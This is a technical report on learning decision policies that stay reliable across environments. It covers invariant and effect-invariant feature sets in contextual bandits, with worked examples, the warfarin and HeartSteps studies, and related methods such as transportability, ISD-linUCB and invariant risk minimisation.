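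In practice, every combination of features must also be possible in every environment, so a log that covers only adults would not support a policy for children. The reward model must also be flexible enough to fit the true relation. A straight line fitted to a curve fits best where there are most patients, so the chosen doses would depend on which hospitals supplied the data.

### What an invariant set guarantees

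When some variables are hidden, patients with the same recorded features may respond differently in different hospitals, so pooling the hospitals' data can fail. But given the features in an invariant set, each action has the same expected reward in every hospital. The best rule based on these features is then also the same, and the analyst can learn it from the hospitals in the log. Choosing an action requires only that the differences in expected reward between actions be the same across hospitals, which is a weaker condition.

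If there are several invariant sets, the analyst finds the best policy for each and keeps the one with the highest expected reward in the log. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well in every environment as giving everyone the same action. The policy picks the best action for each value of the features, so its average reward can't be lower than that of any single action.

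In the original version of the running example, the mean of X2 differs between hospitals. Always taking action 0 earns 1.00 per round where the mean is 1, but −1.00 where it is −1. Choosing action 0 only when X2 is positive earns 1.17 per round in both cases.

A fixed action is a weak baseline, though. Doctors may already use an unstable feature, meaning one that no invariant set can contain, and do well with it in their own hospital. The policy is not guaranteed to improve on their results there.

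With two more assumptions, the best invariant policy has the highest worst-case value of all policies, including those that use every feature:

- For each environment, there is another with the same distribution of features in which the unstable features are unrelated to the hidden variables.
- Every hidden variable directly affects the reward.

The reason is that, by the first assumption, every hospital has a partner with the same mix of recorded features, where the unstable reading X1 carries no information about the gene. A policy that uses X1 can't beat the best rule based on X2 in that partner. The X2 rule gets the same reward in both hospitals, because its reward depends only on the distribution of X2. So for every hospital, a policy that uses X1 does no better in the partner than the X2 rule does in the original. Its worst-case value therefore can't exceed that of the X2 rule.

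Under the second assumption, every hidden variable affects the reward. One invariant set then contains all the others, and the best policy using that set is at least as good in every environment as the best policy using any other invariant set. Without this assumption, the log may not be enough to choose between invariant sets. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example with two hidden variables that affect only the features. Two different pairs of features are invariant, but no larger set is, so one pair might give the better policy in the log and the other in a new hospital.

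The first assumption is harder to judge because it concerns hospitals that nobody has observed. It holds if environments can change the unstable features in arbitrary ways. An analyst who expects a reading always to be at least slightly informative in the same direction should not rely on the assumption.

### What caution costs

In the running example, the best rule based on X2 takes action 0 when X2 is positive. It earns 0.80 per round in every environment.

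Where g = 1, the best estimate of U from X1 is X1/2. The best rule based on both features therefore takes action 0 when X2 + X1/2 is positive. If we use this rule in an environment with a different g, its expected reward is

√(2/π) × (1 + g/2) / √(1 + (g² + 1)/4)

| Environment | X2 alone | Both features, learned where g = 1 | Best rule for that environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
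| g = 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| g = −1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| g = −3 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 1.10 |

The rule learned where g = 1 does better than a rule that uses only X2 whenever g is above 1/4. When g is below −2, the learned rule has a negative expected reward, so even a fixed action, which earns 0, would be better. If g = 0 is possible, no policy can have a worst-case value above 0.80, because X1 is pure noise when g = 0.

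If g stays near 1, discarding X1 loses 0.18 per round and gains nothing. g might stay near 1 if all the hospitals send their samples to one laboratory. A policy that uses X1 is riskier if each new hospital has its own equipment.

The choice also depends on whether we care about the average hospital or the worst one. Suppose g = 1 in three quarters of hospitals and g = −1 in the rest, and the log has the same mix. Pooling the data gives a rule that puts less weight on X1 and takes action 0 when X2 + X1/4 is positive. This rule earns 0.94 in the first kind of hospital and 0.56 in the second, or 0.85 on average, compared with 0.80 for the invariant policy, which uses X2 alone. Pooling is therefore better on average if future hospitals resemble a random sample of those in the log. The invariant policy makes more sense when future hospitals may be unlike those in the log, or when a bad result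 in one hospital would matter more than a small gain in the others.

Saengkyongam and colleagues ran simulations with a similar model and three actions. They trained one policy on X2 and another on both features, using 10,000 records from several environments, and then compared each with the best policy for each new environment. The X2 policy's worst shortfall stayed limited, but the policy using both features could fall much further behind, particularly in environments far from the training ones. In the running example, the rule using X2 alone is never more than 0.33 below the best rule, while the rule learned where g = 1 can be up to 1.93 below it.

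A decision-maker who can collect data in the new hospital can also start with the invariant policy and learn how to use X1 there. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that starting this way could make the experiments safer and reduce the number needed, but they leave this idea to future work.

### Fitting the policy

To find the best policy for an invariant set, the analyst must estimate each action's mean reward given the features in the set. Saengkyongam and colleagues use weighted least squares. They regress the reward on the action and these features, and weight each record by 1 divided by the logging policy's probability of the recorded action. They average the squared errors within each environment first, so that a large hospital counts no more than a small one. The fitted policy picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

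The weights correct for features that influenced the action but are outside the set. Suppose g = 1 and the logging policy took action 0 with probability 0.9 when X1 was positive and 0.5 otherwise. Patients on action 0 then tend to have a high U, and patients on action 1 a low U. An unweighted regression on X2 would overestimate the reward of action 0 by 0.16 and that of action 1 by 0.38. The fitted rule would take action 0 only when X2 is above 0.11, although the correct cut-off is 0. With the weights, both errors disappear in a large log.

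*Invariant Policy Learning* also expresses this mean reward as the average, over records with that action, of the reward divided by the action's probability. The printed formula seems to lack a normalising factor, since it would give twice the true mean if a coin flip chose between two actions. The weighted regression does not have this problem.

The regression estimates become accurate as the log grows if the model can represent the true relation and the logging policy gave every action at least some fixed probability. The analyst repeats the fit for every feature set that passed the invariance test and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward. If no set passed, the method returns no policy. It is safer to estimate the rewards on records not used for fitting, because the highest of many estimates is often high partly by luck.

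### The warfarin study

Saengkyongam and colleagues tried the whole procedure on the records of the 5,700 warfarin patients, with the four clusters of research groups as environments. They used the same ten features as in their search for causes of the reward: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic.

The researchers compared three methods:

- The invariant method took the 20 sets of features with the highest p-values in the invariance test, then kept the three with the highest cross-validated reward.
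- The predictive method kept the three sets with the highest expected reward, whatever their p-values.
- The third method used all ten features.

They trained each method on three clusters, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for every choice of test cluster. All three methods, including the invariant one, performed about equally well on every test cluster.

Saengkyongam and colleagues think the test clusters may not have differed enough from the training clusters. The pooling result suggests another possible reason, which is that there were few important hidden variables, since the records include two genes that strongly predict the right dose.

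The researchers added an unstable feature to create a problem where invariance should matter. They regressed the optimal dose on the two genetic features, multiplied the coefficients by a different number in each cluster, and used the result to calculate a new feature for each patient. They then deleted the genetic features. The genetic features now corresponded to U in the running example, the new feature to X1, and the multiplier to g. The logging policy used both the new feature and body mass index.

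This time the invariant method got a higher reward than the other two in most test clusters. In three of the four clusters, it did almost as well as a benchmark for which the researchers had removed the planted feature by hand. In the fourth, it failed to drop the feature, probably because the feature's relation to the reward varied too little among the three training clusters for the test to detect a difference.

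The researchers also compared sets of features with similar rewards in training. Among these, sets with higher p-values tended to have higher rewards in the test cluster. The correlation was strongest in the cluster where the invariant method had its largest advantage.

This is good evidence that the procedure can find and remove an unstable feature in realistic patient data. But the researchers created the instability themselves, so we learn little about how often real features are that unstable. The failure in one cluster also matters for the worst-case guarantee, which assumes that the analyst knows which sets are invariant. Ranking sets by p-value always produces 20 candidates, even if none is invariant.

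### Correcting for a known difference

Saengkyongam and colleagues don't assume that the analyst knows the causal graph or which mechanisms differ between hospitals. An analyst who knows both can sometimes correct for a change instead of discarding the feature it affects. The theory of transportability describes when this is possible. The analyst marks on a causal graph which mechanisms differ, then checks whether the available data determine the effect of an action in the new environment.

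*Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) studies a case in which the hidden variable is more common in one environment than in another. Suppose a blood test is positive for 80% of people who carry a gene and 20% of people who don't, in every hospital. The old hospital recorded both the gene and the test result, and half of its patients were carriers, so a patient there who tested positive had an 80% chance of being a carrier.

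The new hospital does not record the gene, but 35% of its tests are positive, so the share of carriers must be (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 25%. By Bayes' theorem, a patient who tests positive now has only a 0.80 × 0.25/0.35 = 57% chance of being a carrier. The analyst takes each action's mean rewards for carriers and non-carriers from the old hospital and averages them, using the new probabilities as weights.

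In simulations, Deng and colleagues found that algorithms that reused the old relation between test and reward without correcting it kept losing reward at a constant rate. In the long run, they did worse than algorithms that learned from scratch. The corrected algorithms avoided this problem and learned faster than those that started from scratch. For complex clues such as images, Deng and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the probabilities.

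No set of features is invariant when the share of carriers differs between hospitals, so the approach of Saengkyongam and colleagues would find no policy here, given enough data. The correction requires old records of the hidden variable and a test that works the same way everywhere, so it would fail in the running example, where the relation between the gene and the reading changes.

*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) combines data from several sources. In its motivating example, the best policy in Houston is the worst in Boston. A blood pressure drug works only for patients without some unrecorded trait, and patients with the trait do better without the drug. In Houston, 40% of patients have the trait. If all patients also take the second drug in the example, giving everyone the first drug succeeds 60% of the time and giving it to no one succeeds 40%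 of the time. In Boston, where 70% have the trait, the corresponding success rates are 30% and 70%.

The method splits the expected reward of an action into factors that depend on different mechanisms. It estimates each factor from a data source where that factor's mechanism is the same as in the new environment. For example, it may estimate one factor from ordinary records in one city and another from a randomized trial in a second city.

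If the sources don't determine a factor exactly, they may still give upper and lower bounds on the reward. The algorithm drops any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, then experiments with the rest. The bounds may be wrong if the graph or the marks on it are wrong.

### Uncertain mechanisms

An analyst may know what causes what but not how strong each effect is. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) lets the analyst give a range for each uncertain coefficient in a linear causal model. The range could come from earlier research or from fitting the model separately to data from different cities. An optimizer finds the values within these ranges that lead to the worst outcome, and the method then learns the best policy for those values.

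A more common approach protects against all distributions within a certain distance of the logged data. These can include impossible ones, such as distributions with negative ages, which makes the resulting policies too cautious.

Avery and colleagues compared their method with two of this kind, using data from a field experiment in Michigan. The actions were five ways of encouraging people to vote in the 2006 primary election, and the environments were cities. Their method estimated a policy's worst-case reward more accurately, but the policies it learned were no better than those the other methods learned, and slightly worse at some sample sizes. The researchers attribute this partly to errors in the causal model.

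The method chooses the worst mechanisms before it chooses the policy. Avery and colleagues prove that this order does no harm under their assumptions, including that the analyst can identify the causes of every uncertain variable. If there is a hidden common cause, the worst case can depend on the policy. In the running example, g = −3 is bad for a rule learned where g = 1, but a rule learned where g = −3 would earn 1.10 there and only 0.06 where g = 3.

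### Robust agents and causal models

The methods so far use some causal knowledge or stability to find a robust policy. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result in the opposite direction. Any agent, meaning a decision-maker that pursues a goal, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes. More precisely, someone who knows what the agent would do after each change can reconstruct this model.

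For example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a disease. The doctor scores 1 for treating someone who has the disease or not treating someone who doesn't, and 0 otherwise. With no other information, the best policy is to treat everyone if more than half of the patients have the disease, and no one otherwise.

Suppose we tell the doctor that an accident has infected a random fraction p of the patients, and ask what the policy should be. If the doctor switches to treating everyone when p reaches 2/7, the original share of patients with the disease, q, must satisfy 2/7 + (5/7)q = 1/2, so q = 0.3. We could ask the same question about a population in which an intervention has made everyone smoke. If the doctor switches at a smaller p, the doctor must believe that smoking causes the disease, and we can calculate the size of the believed effect from the new switching point.

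Richens and Everitt prove that we can use questions like these to recover the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect the outcome, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any of these changes.

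The theorem requires an agent that can handle changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, even when it knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model. They also assume that the action affects the outcome directly, not by changing other variables in the model. The contextual bandits in this report meet this assumption, but many other decision problems do not. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions with indirect effects.

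The running example is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, even though the rule based on X2 has the highest worst-case value and contains no information about U or g. The theorem requires low regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible reward in the same environment. The X2 rule has a regret of 0.18 where g = 1 or g = −1. A policy with regret close to zero in every hospital would have to take account of how X1 relates to U in each one. The invariant policy requires less causal knowledge, but it gives up the extra reward that this knowledge would bring.

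The theorem also limits what any algorithm can learn from a log. Suppose the records from one hospital show only that a disease and a symptom often occur together. A drug that suppresses the symptom will make the disease rarer if the symptom causes the disease, but will leave it as common as before if the disease causes the symptom. The right choice of whom to treat after the drug arrives therefore depends on the direction of causation, which no algorithm can determine from these records without further assumptions.

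## When only the effect of the action is stable

Environments often change the reward directly. One hospital may record recovery by a stricter standard than another, so its patients score lower on every dose, or it may have more nurses, so they score higher. No set of features is then invariant, and the method of *Invariant Policy Learning* yields no policy. But if the hospital shifts the reward of every dose by the same amount, the best dose for each patient stays the same.

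In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore require only the difference between actions to be stable.

### Effect-invariant sets

Among cases with the same values of a set of features, the effect of an action is its expected reward minus that of a baseline action, such as no treatment. The set is effect-invariant if these effects are the same in every environment. The choice of baseline doesn't matter, because the difference in expected reward between any two actions is the difference between their effects.

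Equivalently, the expected reward of action a in environment e, given features x, is a sum of two parts:

ψ(x, a) + ν(x, e)

The first part depends on the action but not the environment, and the second on the environment but not the action. Only the first part matters for choosing an action.

The paper's opening example has two environments, e = 1 and e = −1. U is a hidden variable, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and U and every noise term are standard normal:

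- X = eU + noise
- reward = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise

The mean of U given X = x is x/2 in the first environment and −x/2 in the second, which gives these mean rewards:

| Given X = x | e = 1 | e = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 2 + 1.5x | −2 + 0.5x |
| Treated | 3 + 2.5x | −1 + 1.5x |
| Effect of treatment | 1 + x | 1 + x |

The environment changes both the level of the reward and its slope on X, so neither {X} nor the empty set is invariant. But {X} is effect-invariant. In both environments, the best rule based on X is to treat patients with x above −1. This raises the average reward per patient by 1.20 over treating no one, compared with 1.00 for treating everyone. On a sample from this model, the p-value for {X} was 0.01 in a test of full invariance and 0.64 in a test of effect-invariance.

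{X} meets the weaker condition here because U adds the same amount to the reward of both actions. If the effect of treatment were instead 1 + X + U, its mean given X = x would be 1 + 1.5x in one environment and 1 + 0.5x in the other, so {X} would fail this condition too. U also changes the effect in the running example, where it determines which action is better, so X1 remains unstable even under the weaker condition. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the recorded features that modify the effect form an effect-invariant set if they are independent of the hidden variables that modify it and those hidden variables have the same distribution in every environment.

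The condition depends on the scale of the reward. If one hospital's rewards were all twice as large as another's, the effects would also be twice as large, but the best action would be the same. An even weaker condition would require only that the best action be the same everywhere, but Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that this condition is not enough for their guarantees.

### Choosing a policy

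As with invariant sets, the analyst finds the best policy for each effect-invariant set and then keeps the best of these. To compare them, the analyst predicts each policy's average gain over the baseline among the new hospital's patients. This requires the patients' features but not their rewards.

The guarantees are also similar to those for invariant sets. If every set that is effect-invariant in the log is also effect-invariant in the new hospital, the policy does at least as well there as any fixed action. The worst-case guarantee is now about the gain over the baseline action, because no policy can influence the part of the reward that depends only on the environment. It covers all environments with the same distribution of features as the new hospital, and again requires that in at least one of these environments the other features don't help in choosing an action.

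### A test for linear effects

Saengkyongam and colleagues give two tests for effect-invariance with two actions. With more actions, the analyst compares each one with the baseline and corrects for the number of tests. Both tests compare average effects, so the analyst can weight the whole log instead of drawing a small resample.

The first is a Wald test, which checks whether a group of regression coefficients are all zero. Its regression has three parts:

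- a main effect, linear in all the features, with separate coefficients for each environment
- an effect of treatment, linear in the features being tested and common to all environments
- a correction to this effect for each environment

If the set is effect-invariant and the effect is linear, every coefficient in the third part is zero.

The main effect is probably not exactly linear, and this can distort the estimated effects. Suppose treatment does nothing and the reward is X² plus noise, where X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The logging policy treats 80% of patients with X = −1 or 1, and 20% of those with X = 0. An ordinary regression of the reward on X and treatment estimates an effect of 0.56, because treated patients tend to have a higher X². This false effect depends on the mix of patients, so it could differ between hospitals and make a stable effect look unstable.

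To avoid this, the analyst picks a policy that uses only the features being tested, such as a coin flip, and weights each record by its importance weight for that policy. The analyst also centres the treatment variable by subtracting the probability of treatment under that policy, so with a coin flip it becomes 1/2 for treated patients and −1/2 for the others. In the weighted data, the centred variable has mean zero for every combination of features, so it is uncorrelated with any error in the main effect. In the example, the estimated effect falls to zero in a large log.

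The test statistic is

n B̂ᵀ V̂⁻¹ B̂

where n is the number of records, B̂ is the list of estimated corrections and V̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of √n B̂. If the set is effect-invariant, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. The paper's printed formula has V̂ instead of its inverse, which must be a slip, since noisier estimates would then count as stronger evidence of instability.

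### A doubly robust test

The second test doesn't assume that the effect is linear. The analyst uses part of the log to fit a model μ of the reward given the features and action, separately for each environment, and a model p of the probability of treatment. For every record in the rest of the log, the analyst then computes a pseudo-outcome, a number whose average equals the effect of treatment:

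- for a treated patient: μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0) + (reward − μ(x, 1)) / p(x)
- for an untreated patient: μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0) − (reward − μ(x, 0)) / (1 − p(x))

The average pseudo-outcome is correct if either the reward model or the treatment model is correct. In the paper's opening example, the effect for patients with X = 0 is 1 in both environments. The logging policy treats a patient when 1 + X plus standard normal noise is positive, so it treats 84% of these patients. The table shows their average pseudo-outcome with correct and incorrect models. The incorrect reward model always predicts 0, and the incorrect treatment model gives a treatment probability of 0.7.

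| Reward model | Treatment model | Average, e = 1 | Average, e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 2.55 | −0.14 |

With two wrong models, a perfectly stable effect seems to differ greatly between environments.

The last step tests whether the mean pseudo-outcome, given the features in the set, depends on the environment. One option is to regress both the pseudo-outcome and the environment on these features, then check whether the errors of the two regressions are correlated.

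Saengkyongam and colleagues compared the tests on simulated logs of 1,000 to 8,000 records from two environments. Only one of the three features formed an effect-invariant set.

| Simulated reward | Wald test | Doubly robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear main effect and treatment effect | Correct level, higher power | Correct level |
| Nonlinear main effect only | Correct level, slightly higher power | Correct level |
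| Nonlinear main effect and treatment effect | Too many false rejections | Correct level |

The nonlinear main effect greatly reduced the power of the Wald test, though it didn't cause false rejections. Both tests rejected the unstable sets more often as the logs grew. The analyst knew the logging policy's probabilities in all of these simulations, so the results don't show how well the tests work when those probabilities have to be estimated. The tests also don't cover logs from algorithms that change their policy as rewards arrive.

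### The HeartSteps study

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. In its first trial, 37 adults used it for 42 days with a wearable activity tracker. Up to five times a day, about 2.5 hours apart, the app decided at random whether to suggest an activity, such as a short walk. It sent nothing if the person was unavailable, for example if they were already walking.

Saengkyongam and colleagues treated each user as an environment. They dropped users who never interacted with the app, which left 27 users with about 160 records each. The action was whether to send a suggestion, and the reward was the logarithm of the step count in the next 30 minutes. On this scale, a suggestion has the same effect on two users if it increases their steps by roughly the same percentage, even if one walks far more than the other.

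The researchers looked for sets among four features: the time of day, the user's location, how often the user engaged with the app, and how much the user's step count at that time of day had varied over the past week. No set passed a test of full invariance at level 0.05. Five sets passed the Wald test for effect-invariance:

| Features | p-value |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
| Time of day, step variation | 0.58 |
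| Step variation | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, step variation | 0.08 |

Every set that included app engagement had a p-value close to zero, so the relation between engagement and the effect of a suggestion seems to differ from person to person. Location passed only in combination with the time of day, and only narrowly.

The evidence for instability is stronger than the evidence for stability, since an unstable set can pass the test if the test lacks power. The analysis also treats a user's records as independent, apart from differences between times of day. Successive records from one person are probably related, which could make the p-values too small or too large.

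The researchers then checked whether the stable features lead to better policies for new users. They left out one user at a time, found the feature sets that passed the test for the other 26 users, and trained a policy on the best of these sets. They compared it with a policy that used all four features and with one that sent suggestions at random.

The trial was over, so the researchers had to simulate the left-out user. They fitted a linear model to that user's records and drew 1,000 combinations of features and model error from those records. For each combination, the policy chose whether to send a suggestion and the model supplied the reward. A policy's score was its average reward minus the average reward of never sending anything.

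The effect-invariant policy had slightly higher mean and median scores than the other two. It beat the policy with all four features for 17 of the 27 users, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.008. The count alone is weak evidence, because if the two policies were equally good and the users independent, one or the other would win for at least 17 users about a quarter of the time. The 27 comparisons also aren't fully independent, because any two of the training sets share 25 users. The study gives some evidence that dropping app engagement helps with new users, but the gain is small and no real person received suggestions from either policy.

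### Hidden influences on the action

HeartSteps chose its actions at random, so no hidden variable could affect both the action and the reward. In ordinary medical records, hidden variables often do affect both, and the two tests for effect-invariance can then fail. Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026), in *Outstrumental Variable Regression*, show that a stable effect can help solve this problem. They assume that the effect of a dose is linear and the same in every environment, while the level of the outcome may differ.

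Suppose each unit of a drug adds 2 to the outcome in two hospitals. A hidden trait H also adds H to the outcome in the first hospital and 3H in the second. In both, H averages 0 among patients on dose 0, and 1 among patients on doses 1 and 2.

| Dose | Mean outcome, hospital 1 | Mean outcome, hospital 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

If the three doses are equally common, a regression of the outcome on the dose gives a slope of 2.5 in the first hospital and 3.5 in the second. Both are too high, because patients on higher doses have a higher H. The last column shows the difference between hospitals, in which the drug's effect cancels and only the influence of H remains. This difference is the same for doses 1 and 2, so their patients have the same average H. Comparing these two doses therefore gives the correct effect of 2 in either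 hospital.

The general method regresses the outcome on the dose while holding fixed the hospital and the differences between hospitals. It has two main requirements:

- The differences between hospitals must determine the bias from the hidden variable. This fails if H has the same influence everywhere, since the differences are then zero. It always holds if one hospital has no such bias, even if the analyst doesn't know which one.
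- The dose must still vary among patients with the same difference. If the average H rose in a straight line with the dose, every dose would have its own difference, and there would be nothing left to compare.

We can test the second requirement with the data, but not the first. Schur and colleagues prove that a small violation of the first causes only a small bias, as long as enough variation in the dose remains.

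### A few observations from the new environment

A decision-maker with some rewards from the new hospital can learn how the unstable features work there and keep the stable part from the old data. Saengkyongam and colleagues show how to combine the two. If we average the new hospital's effects over the unstable features, we must get back the stable effect. The unstable features can therefore only shift the effect up for some patients and down for others with the same stable features. In a linear model, the effect of an action in the new hospital is

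stable effect + θ × (unstable feature − its mean given the stable features)

and the only number left to learn for each action and unstable feature is θ.

In the running example, action 0 earns 2(X2 + U) more than action 1. The part of this difference that depends on X2 is stable, so the analyst already knows it from a large log and has to learn only how the difference depends on X1. If the new hospital has g = 1 and chooses actions by coin flip for 20 patients, a policy fitted this way earns about 0.96 per round on average, compared with 0.80 for a policy that uses X2 alone and 0.98 for the best possible rule. A policy from a regression that learns everything from the same 20 patients earns about 0.92. The results are the same if the new hospital has g = −1, where the rule learned in the old hospital with g = 1 earns only 0.33. If X1 is pure noise in the new hospital, trying to use it earns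 about 0.04 less per round than using X2 alone.

The general version of this method assumes that the effect is a function of the stable features plus a function of the unstable ones. Saengkyongam and colleagues present it as an extension and report no experiments on it. They also suggest using effect-invariant sets to improve the starting point of algorithms that learn during a trial. Later HeartSteps trials used such an algorithm, but how best to give it the stable part of the effect is still an open question.

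### Stable combinations of features

Sometimes no single feature has a stable relation to the outcome, but a combination of features does. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2024) looks for such combinations in linear models whose coefficients change over time. The method is for prediction and involves no actions.

Their example has two features, which we can call V and W. The coefficients of both change steadily between the start and the end of the data:

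| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of V | 3.60 | 1.87 |
| Coefficient of W | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| Coefficient of 0.87V − 0.5W | 3 | 1 |
| Coefficient of 0.5V + 0.87W | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows describe the same model using two new features, each a weighted sum of V and W. Only the coefficient of the first new feature changes.

To find the combinations, the method searches for a rotation of the features that makes the new features, or groups of them, uncorrelated with one another at every point in time. This step uses only the features. The method then checks which groups have constant coefficients and estimates those coefficients from all the data. If V and W had equal variances and no correlation throughout, every rotation would qualify, and the data could not determine which one to use. Changes in the variances and correlations over time usually solve this problem.

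The stable part can predict the outcome even when there are no recent data. If the same split holds in the future, its predictions are uncorrelated with their errors, so they never do worse than a constant prediction. With a short window of recent data, the analyst can also estimate the changing part, which has fewer coefficients than the full model.

One simulation had 10 features, seven stable dimensions and 6,000 past observations. The stable part explained less variance in the past data than an ordinary regression on all the features, but more after the changing coefficients took new values. With windows of 30 recent observations, adding an estimate of the changing part to the stable part worked better than fitting all 10 coefficients to each window.

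### A bandit algorithm that keeps the stable part

Bandit algorithms for changing environments usually discard old data or give them less weight, and so lose information about whatever has not changed. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, instead use old data to learn the stable part of the reward. Their algorithm, ISD-linUCB, builds on LinUCB and describes each combination of context and action by p numbers. It works as follows:

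1. Use the log to split the p dimensions into stable and changing ones, and estimate the stable coefficients.
2. In each new round, subtract the predicted stable part from the rewards observed since the log ended.
3. Fit the changing coefficients to what remains.
4. Choose the action with the highest plausible reward, given the uncertainty in both parts.

The theory compares algorithms by their regret, summed over T new rounds. For ordinary LinUCB, the upper bound grows like p√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Let r be the number of changing dimensions and N the number of rounds in the log. The bound for the new algorithm grows like

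r√T × (1 + √(T/(λN)) × (√(p − r) + √max(λ, 1/λ)))

where λ is larger when the log covers all p dimensions better. If the log is much longer than the new period, the second term in the outer brackets nearly vanishes and the bound is close to r√T. With 10 dimensions of which three change, p = 10 therefore gives way to r = 3. No algorithm can improve on r√T in general, apart from constants and logarithms.

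The bound requires the changing coefficients to stay constant during the T new rounds, and the log to contain enough variation in every dimension. It also assumes that the estimated split becomes more accurate at the usual rate as the log grows. Lazzaretto and colleagues checked this last assumption only in simulations.

The stable and changing parts must also be uncorrelated. When the data include actions, this depends partly on the logging policy. If the policy's choices make the two parts correlated in the log, the estimate of the stable coefficients can include some of the changing part.

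If the split wrongly labels a stable dimension as changing, the algorithm only has more to learn. But if it labels a changing dimension as stable, the algorithm keeps using an average of old coefficients, and the loss grows with the distance between that average and the current value. The bound doesn't cover either mistake.

The experiments used simulated data with five actions, and the logged actions were chosen at random. In the first two experiments, the algorithm was given the correct split and 2,000 logged rounds, then ran for 100 new ones. Its regret rose roughly in proportion to the number of changing dimensions when the total was fixed at 10. With two changing dimensions and between 3 and 10 in total, its regret stayed about the same as the total grew, while LinUCB's rose steadily.

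The third experiment had seven stable and three changing dimensions, and the algorithm had to estimate the split. With logs of 1,000, 3,500 and 8,000 rounds, it had lower regret than LinUCB over 500 new rounds. Longer logs brought its regret closer to that of a version that was given the split. Two algorithms designed for changing environments did about as well as LinUCB, which is unsurprising because the coefficients didn't change during the new rounds.

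These results support the theory, but they aren't evidence that real rewards have this structure, because the researchers built a stable part into every simulation. They also didn't test the algorithm on rewards that keep changing while it runs. For that case, they suggest applying an existing method, such as a sliding window of recent data, only to the changing part.

The algorithm also requires more stability than choosing an action does. It models the reward itself, so if a hospital's rewards rise by the same amount for every action, the algorithm has to treat that rise as a changing dimension and learn it, while an effect-invariant policy can ignore it.

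## Learned invariant representations and their record on new data

The methods so far start from a list of features and test which features, or which weighted sums of them, are stable. A photograph is recorded as pixels, and no single pixel has a stable relation to what the photograph shows. Stable features, such as the shape of an animal, have to be computed from many pixels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed learning this computation from data from several environments.

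One example is the task of telling cows from camels in photographs. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pasture, and 90% of those in another. A neural network trained on the pooled photographs can do well by using the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The change from 80% to 90% suggests that the relation between background and animal is unstable.

### One predictor for every environment

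A representation Φ is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into one or more numbers. A predictor w turns those numbers into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a pair that solves this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best predictor on Φ in every training environment e

Rₑ is the average error in environment e. For squared error, the best predictor is the mean outcome given the representation, so the constraint requires this mean to be the same in every environment. The condition for an invariant set is stricter because it covers the whole distribution of the outcome, not only its mean.

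One of the paper's examples shows the difference. X1 has variance v, the outcome is X1 plus noise with variance v, and X2 is the outcome plus noise with variance 1. In one environment v is 10 and in the other it is 20. Invariant causal prediction finds no invariant set of features here, because the outcome is noisier in the second environment whichever features we hold fixed. But the mean outcome given X1 equals X1 in both environments, so a representation that keeps only X1 meets the constraint.

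The constrained problem is hard to solve, since checking one representation means finding the best predictor on it in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. In this version, which they call IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number that multiplies it:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(wΦ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

If a prediction is as good as it can be in an environment, making it slightly larger or smaller can't reduce the error there, so the slope is zero. λ sets the weight of the penalty. When λ is 0, the method is ordinary pooled training.

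We can solve the example by hand. Let the prediction be aX1 + bX2. The slope is zero when

v × [(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0

This has to hold for v = 10 and for v = 20, which is possible only if b = 0. Then a must be 0 or 1. Always predicting 0 has a large error, so the method chooses X1. Pooled training would put most of the weight on X2, because X2 tracks the outcome closely in both environments.

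### Coloured digits

The best-known test of the method uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, with two changes to the data:

- The researchers flipped each label with probability 0.25, so a perfect reader of digits would be right 75% of the time.
- They coloured each image red or green to match its label, then switched the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

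Colour therefore predicts the label with 80% or 90% accuracy in training, better than the digit does, but with only 10% accuracy in the test.

| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

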